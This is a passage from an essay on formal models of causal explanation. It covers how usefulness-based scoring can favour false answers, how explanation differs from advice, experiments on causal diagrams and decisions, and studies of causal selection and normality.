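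In the +4 version with perfect maximisers, a literal listener replaces his roof if told about the thatch and keeps it if told about the drought. The speaker therefore mentions the drought only when it alone matters, since only then does she want him to keep the roof. Under the other three rules she mentions the thatch. A pragmatic listener who hears about the drought concludes that thatch is harmless, though the literal meaning of her answer is consistent with two other rules. If she cites the drought when a fire actually requires both, she misleads him more than she would mislead a literal listener.

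Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation by the pragmatic listener's choices:

goodness = (his expected payoff after the explanation) − (his expected payoff without it).

They calculate both payoffs for the true situation, weighting each act by the probability that the listener chooses it. In the +4 version, the thatch answer has a goodness of 0 − (−1) = 1, and the drought answer −1 − (−1) = 0. Costs affect which answer the speaker gives, but the goodness formula does not subtract them, so a needlessly long answer can score as well as a short one.

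Their example, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, shows why the choice between two descriptions of the same cause can matter. A trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at anything red, and a man sees it peck at a scarlet target. He asks why it pecked, because he wants to put on a show with the pigeon and has to buy targets. He knows that scarlet works, but not whether crimson or blue would too. Each of these two colours may or may not work, which makes four possibilities. He scores 1 if he buys exactly the right set of colours and 0 otherwise, so guessing gives him a 1/4 chance of scoring 1.

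"Because the target is red" is literally true if the pigeon pecks at scarlet and crimson, and also if it pecks at every colour. But if it pecked at every colour, a helpful trainer would have said "because the target is coloured". The pragmatic listener therefore buys scarlet and crimson and scores 1, so this answer has a goodness of 1 − 1/4, or 3/4. "Because the target is scarlet" is also true, but he reasons that she would have said "red" if crimson worked too, so he buys only scarlet and scores 0. The goodness of this answer is 0 − 1/4, or −1/4, which makes it worse than saying nothing.

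Philosophers usually explain a preference for "red" over "scarlet" by proportionality, the idea that an explanation should cite a cause at the right level of detail. The model produces this preference without a separate rule about detail, but only because the man's decision depends on the exact range of colours. If he only wanted to see the same target pecked again, either word would serve him equally well.

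### When a false answer scores highest

No term in the goodness formula depends on whether the explanation is true. Nor does any term in the speaker's formula, because she picks whatever answer leads the listener to the best payoff. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) explains that in earlier models in the framework, the speaker instead tries to make the listener's beliefs accurate. Her utility in those models is the logarithm of the probability he gives to the true situation. She never makes a false statement, because it would reduce that probability to 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

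When explanations are scored by the payoff of a listener who sometimes makes the worse choice, a lie that pushes him further towards the better choice scores higher than the truth. The neighbour with β = 1 and the original payoffs has a 27% chance of keeping his dangerous roof after the thatch answer. If the speaker exaggerates the danger, so that the neighbour thinks keeping the roof has a payoff of −2 instead of −1, that chance falls to 12% and his true payoff rises from −0.27 to −0.12.

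Even a listener who always chooses the option with the lowest expected loss can gain from a falsehood. Suppose a lamp fell over and burned the house, and the thatch played no part. The neighbour thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the thatch was the cause. Replacing his own thatched roof would cost him 5. Keeping it would cost him 10 if thatch is dangerous, if his roof timbers are rotten, or both. He thinks there is an independent 1/10 chance that the timbers are rotten, so his expected loss from keeping the roof is 3.25, and he plans to keep it. But the timbers are in fact rotten. If the speaker truthfully tells him about the lamp, he keeps the roof and loses 10. If she falsely blames the thatch, he replaces the roof and loses 5. The true answer has a goodness of 0 and the false one a goodness of 5. She could help him as much by telling him about the timbers, but that would not explain why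 the house burned.

A false answer can do better in this way only if no true answer would lead the listener to the best act. If the listener is a perfect maximiser and the payoffs are those of the original example, the thatch answer already leads the listener to the best act, so a lie could not do better.

The formula would still fail if the listener were pragmatic. If he knew that the speaker cared only about his payoff, he would realise that she would say the thatch caused the fire whenever he needed a new roof, whether because thatch is dangerous or because his timbers are rotten. He would take "because the roof was thatched" to mean only that he should get a new roof, so he would replace it without learning what had burned the house.

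With the original payoffs, a literal listener who maximises perfectly replaces his roof after either answer, so the speaker has no reason to prefer one answer to the other under any rule, even one that makes it false. A pragmatic listener who understands this learns nothing from what she says, not even that the thatch was a cause. Harding and colleagues therefore need some commitment to truth just to keep "because" informative.

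The simplest repair is to apply the formula only to true answers. Harding and colleagues already hold that an explanation must give causal information, so they could naturally add that the information must be correct. The lie about the thatch would then not count as an explanation at all, so the formula would not apply to it. But they aim to derive the familiar merits of explanations from usefulness alone, and they would have to stipulate truth as a separate requirement. The repair would also exclude harmless approximations. If it had rained once during the drought, "because there hadn't been any rain" would be false, but few people would object to it.

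### Can usefulness make a speaker honest?

Another reply is that lies are useful only when the speaker considers a single decision. Suppose the neighbour with the rotten timbers must also decide whether to replace the thatched roof on his barn, which is in good condition. If he believes the lie, he replaces both roofs and loses 10 in total. If he hears the truth, he keeps both and also loses 10, all of it on the house, so the lie no longer has an advantage. With two sound barns, he would lose 15 by believing the lie and 10 by believing the truth.

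Sumers and colleagues' 2021 simulations support the same conclusion. A listener chooses one of three objects, whose colours and shapes are each worth some number of points. Green, for example, is worth 2 points, blue −2 and a circle 1. A speaker who knows all the values may send one message, true or false, about the value of one feature. One of the simulated speakers, like Harding and colleagues' speaker, tries to make the listener's payoff as high as possible.

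This speaker told the truth only 36% of the time, averaged over the 84 possible sets of three objects. She might say that circles are worth 2 to steer the listener towards a circle that happened to be the best choice. He averaged 1.28 points with her, against 0.54 with a speaker who chose true messages at random. But if he had carried his false beliefs into all the other possible choices, he would have averaged 0.52 points, slightly less than with the random truth-teller.

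Sumers and colleagues then had the speaker choose her message with all nine objects in view. She chose fairly well but not perfectly, telling the truth 53% of the time, and the listener's average over the sets of three rose to 0.95. A speaker who chose perfectly always told him, truthfully, that green was worth 2, which raised his average to 1.28. With three objects in view, even a perfect speaker told the truth only 49% of the time.

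A speaker who has many decisions in view therefore has more reason to be honest, but her honesty depends on the mix of decisions and on her being unable to adjust her lies to each one. The simulations involve no human participants, and the listener believes everything he hears. People stop trusting a neighbour once they find out she has lied to them, so a speaker has a further reason to be honest that the simulations leave out.

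### Weighing truth against usefulness

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) later stopped trying to derive truthfulness from usefulness. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, they gave the speaker both goals. They wanted to settle an old dispute about the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation generally try to say what is true and relevant. In their model, truthfulness concerns what the listener comes to believe, and relevance concerns how well the listener then acts.

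They tested the model with a mushroom-foraging game, described in *Signaling Bandits*, part of the documentation for Linglib, a code library of theories of language. A mushroom's colour is worth +2 if it is green, 0 if red and −2 if blue, and its texture is worth +1 if it is spotted, 0 if solid and −1 if striped. A participant tells someone else the value of one feature. When there are no green mushrooms to choose from, saying "green is +2" is true but useless, while saying "spots are +2" is false but can lead the listener to the best mushroom available.

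The speaker's utility, leaving out costs, is:

λ × (usefulness) + (1 − λ) × (truthfulness).

Usefulness is the listener's expected payoff, and truthfulness is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The weight on usefulness, λ, ranges from 0 for a speaker who cares only about truth to 1 for a speaker who cares only about the listener's payoff, like Harding and colleagues' speaker. Conditions favoured truthfulness for some participants, relevance for others, and neither for a third group. In one experiment participants could choose any of 30 messages, and in the other they decided whether to endorse particular statements.

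The table gives the fitted weights. It also gives the number of points, calculated from the formula, that a false message must add to the listener's expected payoff before the speaker rates it as highly as a true one.

| Condition | λ, free choice | Points needed | λ, endorsement | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring truthfulness | 0.35 | 3.7 | 0.15 | 11.3 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
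| Favouring relevance | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.2 |

The best possible mushroom is worth 3 points and the worst −3, so no message could add more than 6 points. In the endorsement task, speakers with the weight fitted to the condition favouring truthfulness would therefore never rate a lie above a true statement. In the neutral condition, a lie had to help quite a lot to be rated above a true statement. Sumers and colleagues conclude that people try to be both truthful and helpful, and that when these goals conflict, they trade one off against the other without giving either strict priority.

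This result is evidence against the view that speakers care only about payoffs, and against the view that they never say anything false. It also fits a caution in *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* that models with a single measure of overall utility are worse at explaining how people weigh their options in a particular conversation. But the neutral weights differ between the two experiments (0.55 and 0.75), so people don't seem to trade off truth and usefulness at the same rate in every task.

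The weights are harder to apply to explanations. With a weight of 0.55, the lie about the thatch would still score higher than the truth, since it saves the neighbour 5 points and needs to save him only 1.6. But those points are arbitrary. If we counted the same losses in units ten times as large, the lie would save him 0.5, and the truth would score higher. The mushroom game had a fixed scale because the experimenters set the points. For a roof, someone would have to say how much money saved or danger avoided justifies one departure from the truth, and neither Sumers and colleagues' model nor Harding and colleagues' formula specifies this.

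The mushroom experiments also concern what speakers choose to say, which may differ from what makes an explanation good. A doctor might exaggerate a risk to get a patient to take his pills, and most people might do the same, without anyone thinking she had explained his illness well. Evidence from listeners bears more directly on quality. *Relevance Is Socially Rewarded, But Not at the Price of Accuracy* (Altay and Mercier, 2020) reports two online experiments, with 801 participants, on how people judge sources of information. As the title indicates, people reward a source for being relevant, but not if it is inaccurate.

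Harding and colleagues could add a truthfulness term to their goodness formula, as Sumers and colleagues did for speakers, or they could admit only true answers. Either change would deal with the rotten timbers case, though the truthfulness term would need enough weight. Their comparison of the thatch and drought answers would still hold, since both answers are true and only the payoffs distinguish them. But they would have to give up the claim that an explanation's only merit is its usefulness to the listener.

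## How does an explanation differ from a recommendation?

A speaker who knows the truth and wants to help could tell the neighbour to replace his roof without explaining why. In the original example, the neighbour would do well to follow this advice, and he would have nothing to work out for himself. Harding and colleagues still hold that explaining differs from recommending, and they support this by giving the neighbour a second possible goal.

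In the new version, the speaker knows that the neighbour is thinking about replacing his thatched roof, but she doesn't know why. He may be afraid of a fire, or he may be tired of looking after the house and hope that it burns down so that he can collect the insurance. In the second case, he would want a new roof only for its looks, and only if thatch has nothing to do with fires. She thinks the two goals are equally likely. If she says "because the roof was thatched", he will form the same belief about thatch whichever goal he has, but he will replace the roof if he fears a fire and keep it if he wants the money.

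Harding and colleagues get the payoffs for the second goal by swapping the two rows of the original payoff table, so that keeping the roof is worth 0 under every rule. They don't work out what advice would achieve. The table below shows what it would achieve, assuming that listeners obey it, for listeners who always choose the act with the higher expected payoff, in the version where being right about a harmless roof is worth +4.

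| What he hears | He fears a fire | He wants the insurance money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | keeps, −1 | replaces, −1 | −1 |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | replaces, 0 | keeps, 0 | 0 |
| "Because there was a drought" | keeps, −1 | replaces, −1 | −1 |
| "Replace your roof" | replaces, 0 | replaces, −1 | −0.5 |
| "Keep your roof" | keeps, −1 | keeps, 0 | −0.5 |

Each piece of advice helps only one neighbour, while the thatch answer helps both and the drought answer helps neither. The speaker can pick the useful cause here without knowing which goal the listener has, because both goals depend on whether thatch contributes to fires.

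In the model, an explanation changes only the listener's beliefs, and he then chooses according to his own payoffs. A recommendation tells him what to choose, so the adviser has to estimate his payoffs herself, and she may get them wrong.

She could cover both goals with conditional advice, such as "replace it if you fear a fire, and keep it if you want one". But she would need another clause for a neighbour who wants to store hay under the roof, and another for one about to buy a thatched cottage. If she gives an explanation instead, she doesn't have to list the goals.

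A listener can also infer an explanation from advice. If the neighbour who wants the money hears "replace your roof", and knows she thinks he is afraid of fires, he can infer that thatch is dangerous and keep his thatched roof. This works only if he can tell which goal and which reason she had in mind. She might have noticed that his roof timbers were rotten, in which case he would learn nothing about thatch from her advice.

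### When advice is better

Harding and colleagues concede that when a listener has one particular choice to make, and both parties know it, he would usually ask for a recommendation instead of an explanation. This is an odd concession, because their basic roof example is such a case. With the original payoffs and a listener who sometimes chooses badly (β = 1), the thatch answer gave the neighbour a 73% chance of replacing his roof. The recommendation "Replace your roof" would do better if he were more than 73% likely to follow it.

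Advice has almost no advantage over explanation for a listener who reasons well, because he replaces the roof almost every time once he hears about the thatch. So the case for advice is strongest when the speaker knows the goal, the listener trusts her, and he would have trouble working out the consequences himself.

Shortage of time has the same effect. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked people about Amy, who has type 2 diabetes. She goes for a longer run than usual and eats a big breakfast, and then feels hot and shaky, with blurred vision. Someone using causal knowledge to help her has to work out from the symptoms that her blood sugar is low, and then that a can of ordinary soda will raise it fastest. Another option was an insulin injection, which would lower it further. A friend who knows all this should tell her to drink the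 soda and explain later.

But Amy needs the explanation later. On another day her blood sugar might be too high, and if she remembers only the advice, she might drink a soda then too. The neighbour who heard only "replace your roof" has a similar problem when he builds a barn.

Advice also gives the listener less to check. Suppose the neighbour knows that his own thatch has a fire-resistant coating. If the speaker blames the thatch of the burnt house, the neighbour can ask whether that roof had the same coating. If she only tells him to replace his roof, he doesn't know that the coating matters, and he may spend the money for nothing. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *How causal information affects decisions* that when a software suggestion looks wrong, a person needs to be able to trace how it follows from the data and the goal.

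### Causes that nobody can change, or that cost too much to change

A speaker can have good reason to mention a cause that the listener can't do anything about, which would not be true if explanations were just recommendations. Such causes can matter a great deal to a decision. A camper who hears that lightning started a forest fire can't prevent the next strike, but she can leave the hilltop when a storm approaches. The explanation should cite the lightning because her best choice depends on it.

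Lightning is a harder case for what Woodward calls the optimal intervention account, the view that people cite the cause on which it would be best to intervene. Its supporters usually judge the best target only by how often each cause occurs. By that measure, lightning is a better target than dry leaves, because lightning is rare and leaves are nearly always there. Woodward points out that ease of intervention ought to count too. A lit match is a good target in both respects because it is rare and easy to produce, whereas lightning is rare but very hard to produce or prevent. He suggests testing whether the difficulty of intervening independently affects which cause people select.

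Harding and colleagues can include the cost of acting in a payoff table, as they do for the roof. But the manipulation game they use when the speaker doesn't know the listener's plans gives the same reward for changing any variable that would change the outcome, whether that means sweeping up leaves or stopping a storm.

Costs can decide which explanation is best even when every cause can be changed. Suppose the neighbour expects another dry summer, and his house will certainly burn if the true rule allows it. A fire would cost him 12. A new roof costs 5, and watering the ground around the house, which has the same effect on fire as ending the drought, costs 1. He again starts with four equally likely rules, and the true one is that a fire requires both thatch and drought.

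If he hears nothing, his cheapest plan is to do both, at a cost of 6, because watering alone leaves a 1/2 chance of a fire and so has an expected cost of 7. If he hears about the thatch, he still does both, because watering alone and a new roof alone each have an expected cost of 9. If he hears about the drought, watering alone fails only under the rule that either cause is enough. Its expected cost falls to 5, so he only waters the ground. Watering is in fact enough, so he spends 1 instead of 6. The drought answer therefore saves him 5, while the thatch answer saves him nothing. If the two prices were swapped, the thatch answer would save him 5 and the drought answer would save him nothing.

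A speaker may find it hard to know how difficult an action would be for a listener, because this differs from person to person. Kleinberg and colleagues asked people to explain their choices in everyday questions about health and money, and many mentioned how feasible an action would be. One thought that keeping to a healthy diet was the hardest option, while another called it "one of the easier options". An adviser who recommended a diet to both would have misjudged one of them. If she instead explained that diet and exercise both affect weight, each could judge which was easier for them.

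### Knowing what to leave alone

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, defines several kinds of explanation by what a person could do with them. The paper is mainly about explaining the output of machine-learning systems (XAI stands for "explainable artificial intelligence"), but its definitions apply to causal models in general. Beckers assumes that the causal model is fully known and involves no chance.

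Its main example is a bank that grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings comes to more than 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. People with more than a million in savings also rent a safety deposit box. Everyone who has a box therefore gets a loan, and a system that learned only from past applications might use boxes to predict who gets one. But it would be absurd to advise someone to rent a box to get a loan. By contrast, anyone who saves 45,001 will get the loan whatever their income.

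A true causal explanation can also mislead. Suppose an applicant has an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000, which result in savings of 40,000, and so qualifies. The bank explains that this income and deposit are enough. The applicant decides that such large savings are unnecessary and spends 20,000 of them, and the bank turns the application down. Beckers's remedy is for an explanation to specify both the factors that are enough for the outcome and the variables that must be left alone. Here the savings must stay at the level that results from the income and deposit.

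The same point applies to people who have already been refused. One applicant earns 75,000 and has savings of 25,000. If the savings stayed fixed, the applicant would need an income above 100,000 to be approved. But a higher income also increases savings, so an income above 85,000 is enough, as long as the applicant doesn't spend the extra savings. Most methods for producing such explanations assume that the inputs don't influence one another. Beckers proves that the different kinds of sufficient explanation are the same under this assumption, so these methods can't express the difference between the two figures.

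Beckers also uses action to decide what counts as an actual cause. A short circuit starts a fire in an office, the fire sets off the sprinklers, and the building survives. If the sprinklers work, a fire is enough to ensure that the building doesn't burn down, but nobody should start a fire to protect a building. Having no fire would also have been enough, without relying on sprinklers, which can fail. So Beckers does not count the fire as a cause of the building's survival.

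These definitions establish what would follow from an action, but they don't involve a listener, so they don't determine which of many correct explanations a speaker should give. For example, a rich applicant with an income of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000 would have got the loan with no income at all, because her deposit was enough by itself. On Beckers's definition, her income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 was still a cause, since at 200,000 her income alone would not have been enough. Beckers notes that this is useful to her if she wants to change jobs and spend her savings. If she plans to do neither, it is of no use to her, and Harding and colleagues' measure of goodness would rank it low.

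Their own example could benefit from Beckers's extra detail. If a fire requires both thatch and drought, removing the thatch prevents one whatever the weather, but keeping the thatch is not enough to cause one. "Because the roof was thatched" gives the frightened neighbour all the information he needs, but the neighbour who wants the money learns only that he shouldn't remove his thatch. If he also has to decide when to cancel the lease on his new flat, he needs to hear that there won't be a fire without a drought.

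### Do people decide better with causal information?

The listeners discussed so far could turn causal facts into choices with at most occasional slips. Zheng and colleagues tested real people in four online experiments. In the first, 1,718 participants advised a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight while still enjoying college. They could recommend walking for half an hour every weekend, eating a healthy diet, avoiding friends or watching less television, and the researchers counted the diet as correct. About a third saw only the question, while the others also saw a text or a diagram about the causes of weight gain.

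A second experiment asked about a man with type 2 diabetes who was going out for hamburgers with friends. The best option was to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, because it combined diet with exercise. The third experiment repeated both questions with new participants and asked how confident they were. The table shows the percentage who chose the correct answer.

| Question | No causal information | Causal text | Causal diagram |
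|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Weight, repeated | 89.1% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes, people without it | 69.9% | not used | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people without it, repeated | 66.9% | not used | 86.6% |

If we count a correct choice as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the first weight diagram had an average goodness of about −0.09 and the first diabetes diagram about +0.17. Confidence changed in the same direction as accuracy. With the diagram, the share of people who felt very confident fell from 83% to 70% on the weight question and rose from 42% to 69% on the diabetes question.

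Zheng and colleagues think familiarity explains the difference. Nearly everyone has ideas about losing weight, and new information may be hard to combine with them, while people without diabetes have few beliefs about managing it. Fewer people with diabetes answered correctly with a diagram (50%) than without one (62%), which fits this explanation, but there were only 23 of them and the drop was not statistically significant.

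The wrong answers suggest that the diagram also did harm by drawing some people towards weaker options, even though it was accurate. With the diagram, the share who recommended the weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5%, and the share who recommended avoiding friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4%. The diagram included exercise, but a half-hour walk once a week fell short of the amount it gave. It also connected social life to weight, though only indirectly. The drought answer likewise draws the neighbour towards a weaker option when it makes him more likely to keep his roof.

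In the fourth experiment, causal information lowered accuracy from 70% to 58% on a question about saving for retirement, whether or not participants had managed a retirement plan. The earlier gain did not recur on a new diabetes question, where 69% of people without diabetes chose correctly with no information and 66% did with a text or a diagram. The evidence that causal information helps novices is therefore weaker than the evidence that it harms decisions about familiar matters.

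The participants could follow causal diagrams in general. On invented problems, such as choosing which switches would make a conveyor belt run fastest, they chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 58% for real questions with a text and 65% for real questions with a diagram. But real questions may be harder, and they also require a step that the invented ones don't, from "exercise affects weight" to a judgement about a particular walk.

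### Fewer causes, better choices

A speaker who cites only the causes that a decision depends on should avoid some of this harm. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested something close to this in *Less is more*. In their first experiment, 263 people answered four questions about managing weight. One group saw a large diagram of many factors with every question. Another saw only the part of the diagram with the causal paths that mattered for the correct answer to each question. A third group saw no diagram. Kleinberg and Marsh then extended the comparison to twelve topics in health, money, life choices and social issues.

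Averaged over the twelve topics in *Less is more*, accuracy was about 57% with no diagram, 68% with the simple one and 59% with the complex one. The complex diagram contained everything in the simple one, so people gained little from seeing the relevant causes if they had to find them among others. For choosing a college, accuracy was 44% with no diagram, 50% with the simple one and 28% with the complex one. But for saving money, saving for retirement and buying a house, topics on which people tend to have views already, accuracy was slightly lower with the simple diagram than with none.

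Later experiments tested how much extra information it takes to make choices worse. Highlighting the relevant paths in a complex diagram helped people, much as removing the rest did. Adding a little irrelevant information to a simple diagram made choices worse overall, but the effect depended on the topic. In *Less is more*, accuracy fell from 64% to 48% for choosing a college but rose from 75% to 83% for saving money.

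These results fit the idea that a good explanation cites what the listener's decision depends on, but they are weaker evidence that explanations help more than advice. A diagram that contains only the path to the right answer comes close to recommending that answer, especially when the other three options don't appear in it. The experiments compared giving people a diagram to giving them no information, not to giving them plain advice such as "choose the healthy diet". To test the difference, researchers could give one group advice and another an explanation, and then change the person's goal or ask about a new decision. The explanation should help more than the advice after the change, if people can use it.

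The more recent study by Kleinberg and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they can. Each of its 337 participants answered four questions, and each question was randomly assigned no information, a text or a diagram. Accuracy was 61.6% with no information, 53.5% with a text and 50.1% with a diagram. Causal information had already done harm on two of the four questions, those about weight and retirement, so the average probably overstates how often it does harm in general.

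Among participants given no causal information, those who said they had relied on prior knowledge, their own experience or what seemed feasible tended to choose correctly. Among those given a diagram, these ways of reasoning were no longer associated with correct choices. People who read a text that partly matched their beliefs did worse, perhaps because reconciling two partly matching accounts is harder than relying on one. The listener in Harding and colleagues' model always combines new information with his beliefs correctly, so he does not have this difficulty.

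People don't always want the explanation that serves them best. In the last experiment of *Less is more*, participants could choose how much information to see. Simple diagrams led to the best choices, while people who sought out the most complex information did worse, as did those who thought they needed none. *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, by Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh, also describes how people prefer complex explanations for complex matters, even though they may not be able to use all the information.

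People in this experiment seem to favour explanations that lead them to choose worse. This is a problem for the claim that an explanation is good to the extent that it improves the listener's decision, because Harding and colleagues want their measure to match people's judgements of which explanations are good. They could reply that someone who asks for the full diagram has more than one decision in mind, and that the experimenters scored only one. Experimenters could easily check this by letting people keep the diagram they chose and asking them a dozen different questions about the same topic.

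## Which cause should be cited when the listener's plans are unknown?

A speaker often doesn't know what a listener will do with her answer. A stranger at a bus stop who asks why a house in the next street burned down may be a thatcher, an insurer or someone passing the time. Harding and colleagues suggest that the speaker should tell him something that would generally help a person control whether such fires happen. Their manipulation game stands in for whatever he actually plans to do.

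### Scoring the game

The stranger has to pick one variable, thatch or drought. His score is the probability that changing only that variable would start or prevent a house fire. Suppose a fifth of houses have thatched roofs, four summers in five bring a drought, and the two are independent.

| Situation | Probability | Change that would alter the outcome if a fire takes both | Change that would alter the outcome if either is enough |
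|---|---|---|---|
| Thatch, drought | 0.16 | either one | none |
| Thatch, no drought | 0.04 | drought | thatch |
| No thatch, drought | 0.64 | thatch | drought |
| No thatch, no drought | 0.16 | none | either one |

If a fire requires both thatch and drought, changing the thatch would alter the outcome in 80% of situations (0.16 + 0.64), because each cause matters only when the other is present, and droughts are common. Changing the drought would alter it in 20% (0.16 + 0.04). If either cause is enough, the figures swap, because each cause then matters only when the other is absent, and thatch is usually absent.

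The stranger doesn't know which rule is true. If he gives the four possible rules equal probability, each variable has an expected score of 0.5, so he might as well pick at random. The explanation "Because the roof was thatched" rules out "only drought matters", which raises the expected score for thatch to 2/3 and lowers the one for drought to 1/3. So he picks thatch, and he would pick drought if the speaker cited the drought. He doesn't need to know which cause is rarer, because these expected scores don't depend on the frequencies. But the speaker does need to know, because the stranger will pick whichever cause she cites. If a fire actually requires both causes, citing the thatch raises his true score from 0.5 to 0.8, and citing the drought lowers it to 0.2. She should therefore cite the rare cause when the effect requires both and the common cause when either is enough.

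The game's scores don't depend on whether the stranger wants to start fires or prevent them, but one cause can score higher only because it is more useful for one of those goals. If a fire takes both causes, thatch scores higher because of the dry summers in which adding thatch to a house would start a fire. This doesn't help someone who only wants to prevent fires, because removing either cause would always work. If either cause is enough, drought scores higher because of the fires that ending the drought would prevent, but an arsonist would have no preference between the causes. Woodward describes an argument that this doesn't matter, because the cause with the higher score is better for one goal and no worse for the other. That is a good argument for a speaker who doesn't know the goal, provided that the two causes are equally easy to change.

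### Do people single out causes in this pattern?

The speaker's choice depends on the difference between the two causes' scores. If a fire requires both causes, thatch's score minus drought's score equals the frequency of drought minus the frequency of thatch. People who reason as the model describes should therefore be more likely to cite a cause when it is rarer, and less likely to cite it when the other cause is rarer. If either cause alone is enough to start a fire, both effects should reverse.

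Psychologists had found most of this pattern before Harding and colleagues proposed the game. In *Causal Supersession*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues gave 120 people a story in which Bill's wife finds the left half of a pair of bookends in an antique shop. Bill then either buys the right half from a friend or steals it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each spouse caused the couple to own the pair. Bill's average rating was 5.0 when he bought his half and 5.7 when he stole it. His wife's was 4.8 when he bought it and 3.0 when he stole it, though she did the same thing in both versions.

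Kominsky and colleagues think people rate Bill's wife lower when he steals the bookend because the theft makes them imagine him not stealing it, in which case her purchase would not have completed the pair. People can't just be dividing a fixed amount of credit between the couple, because the two ratings added up to 9.75 when Bill bought the bookend and only 8.67 when he stole it.

Rarity has the same effect. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes another experiment by Kominsky and colleagues, in which Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice add up to more than a set number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11, a 1 in 36 chance, than when he needed more than 2, a 35 in 36 chance.

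Icard and colleagues then tested whether the preference for abnormal causes reverses when either cause alone is enough. In one of their stories, Suzy arrives at the office at nine, as she should, and Billy arrives at the same moment, with or without permission. Their arrival sets off a motion detector, which needs two people in one version and only one in another. Participants rated how much Billy caused it to go off. Other stories replaced the broken rule with an unlikely event, such as approval from a committee that almost never approves anything. Each of the two experiments recruited 480 people, of whom 426 and 370 remained after the researchers excluded those who answered questions about the story wrongly. The table shows the average ratings.

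| Why the cause was abnormal | Structure | Rating when normal | Rating when abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke a rule | Both required | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| It was unlikely | Both required | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| It broke a rule | Either enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| It was unlikely | Either enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

When the cause broke a rule, the reversal is smaller than the original effect, but it appears in both experiments. A wish to blame Billy would not easily explain it, since people called him less of a cause when he had done something wrong.

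Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, found the same pattern in a scenario without people. Participants watched animations in which balls A and B roll towards a stationary ball E. Each must first pass a blocker, and one blocker lets a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%, the same frequencies as drought and thatch above. In one version, E rolls through a gate only if both balls hit it, while in the other a single hit is enough. Participants first saw ten clips, from which they could learn how often each blocker let a ball through. They then saw both balls get through and chose whether E went through the gate because A got past its blocker or because B did. They chose the ball that rarely gets through when E needed both hits, and the ball that usually gets through when E needed only one.

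The most detailed data come from Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*. In the first experiment, Joe wins a dollar if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another. The chance of drawing each colour varied in ten steps from 10% to 100%, giving 100 combinations, and 999 participants gave 4,964 ratings of how much the green ball caused the win. In a second experiment, either ball was enough to win. All four predicted effects appeared, including one that earlier studies had missed, which was that when either ball was enough, people rated the green ball as more of a cause if the blue ball was less likely to be drawn. But the ratings also rose and fell unevenly across the range of probabilities, in ways that none of the theories the paper examined fully captured.

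When Joe needs both balls, the game's score for green equals the chance of drawing blue, so it doesn't depend on how rare green is. But people rated green as more of a cause when it was rarer. The game can explain this only if a rating for green reflects how much better it would be to cite green than to cite blue.

The game has more trouble explaining the effect of broken rules, because it uses only probabilities. Supposing that people treat forbidden acts as unlikely does not account for a version of the pen story that Icard and colleagues describe. In it, professors always take pens although they are not allowed to, and assistants never do although they are. When one of each takes a pen on the same day and the pens run out, the game favours citing the assistant, the rare cause. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. This result fits Hitchcock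 and Knobe's suggestion that it is better to correct a wrong than to inconvenience someone innocent, but the game does not include that consideration.

Participants in all these experiments knew how the outcome depended on the causes and how normal each cause was, so they had nothing to learn from an explanation like "because the roof was thatched". Harding and colleagues propose that people make such judgements by imagining they are speaking to a listener who is playing the game. Since the experiments included no listener, they can't show whether participants had one in mind. Experiments that vary a listener's goal test this more directly.

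### What listeners learn from the choice of cause

If speakers choose causes in this pattern, listeners who know the pattern can infer facts about the situation from the cause a speaker cites. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg give an example in *Inference From Explanation*. Suzy has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which is which. When Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy, her flatmate can infer that anatomy was probably her weak subject.

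Suzy's words don't imply that anatomy was her weak subject, because passing anatomy was a cause of her admission whichever subject she was bad at. The inference depends on how likely she was to choose those words in each case. Suppose people in her position mention the weak subject 80% of the time. A flatmate who began with no idea which subject was weak should then be 80% sure it was anatomy.

Kirfel and colleagues tested two such inferences. In their first experiment, participants knew the causal structure and inferred how normal the cited cause was. In the second, participants knew how normal the cited cause was and inferred whether the outcome had required both causes or only one. Participants made both inferences whether "normal" meant frequent or permitted.

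The model predicts the second inference too. A speaker who chooses answers by the game's scores never cites the rare thatch when either cause alone is enough. So a stranger who knows that thatch is rare, and hears that the house burned because of it, can infer that tiles would have saved the house. The answer's literal meaning allows that the house would have burned even with tiles.

These experiments are good evidence that listeners know the pattern and that "because" communicates more than its literal meaning. They are not evidence that speakers follow the pattern in order to show people where to intervene, and Kirfel and colleagues do not try to explain why speakers follow it. In their account, a listener needs to know only when people find it natural to say "because", not why.

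### Two other explanations of the pattern

Icard and colleagues explain the pattern by how people imagine alternatives, with no reference to listeners. They suggest that when people judge whether thatch caused the fire, they sometimes imagine the house without thatch and sometimes with it, and that they imagine the more normal case more often. When they imagine it without thatch, they keep the drought and check whether the fire still happens, which tests whether thatch was necessary. When they imagine it with thatch, they let the weather vary and check whether the house burns, which tests whether thatch is sufficient. Averaged over many such imaginings, this gives:

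strength of a cause = (chance that it is absent) × (necessity) + (chance that it is present) × (sufficiency).

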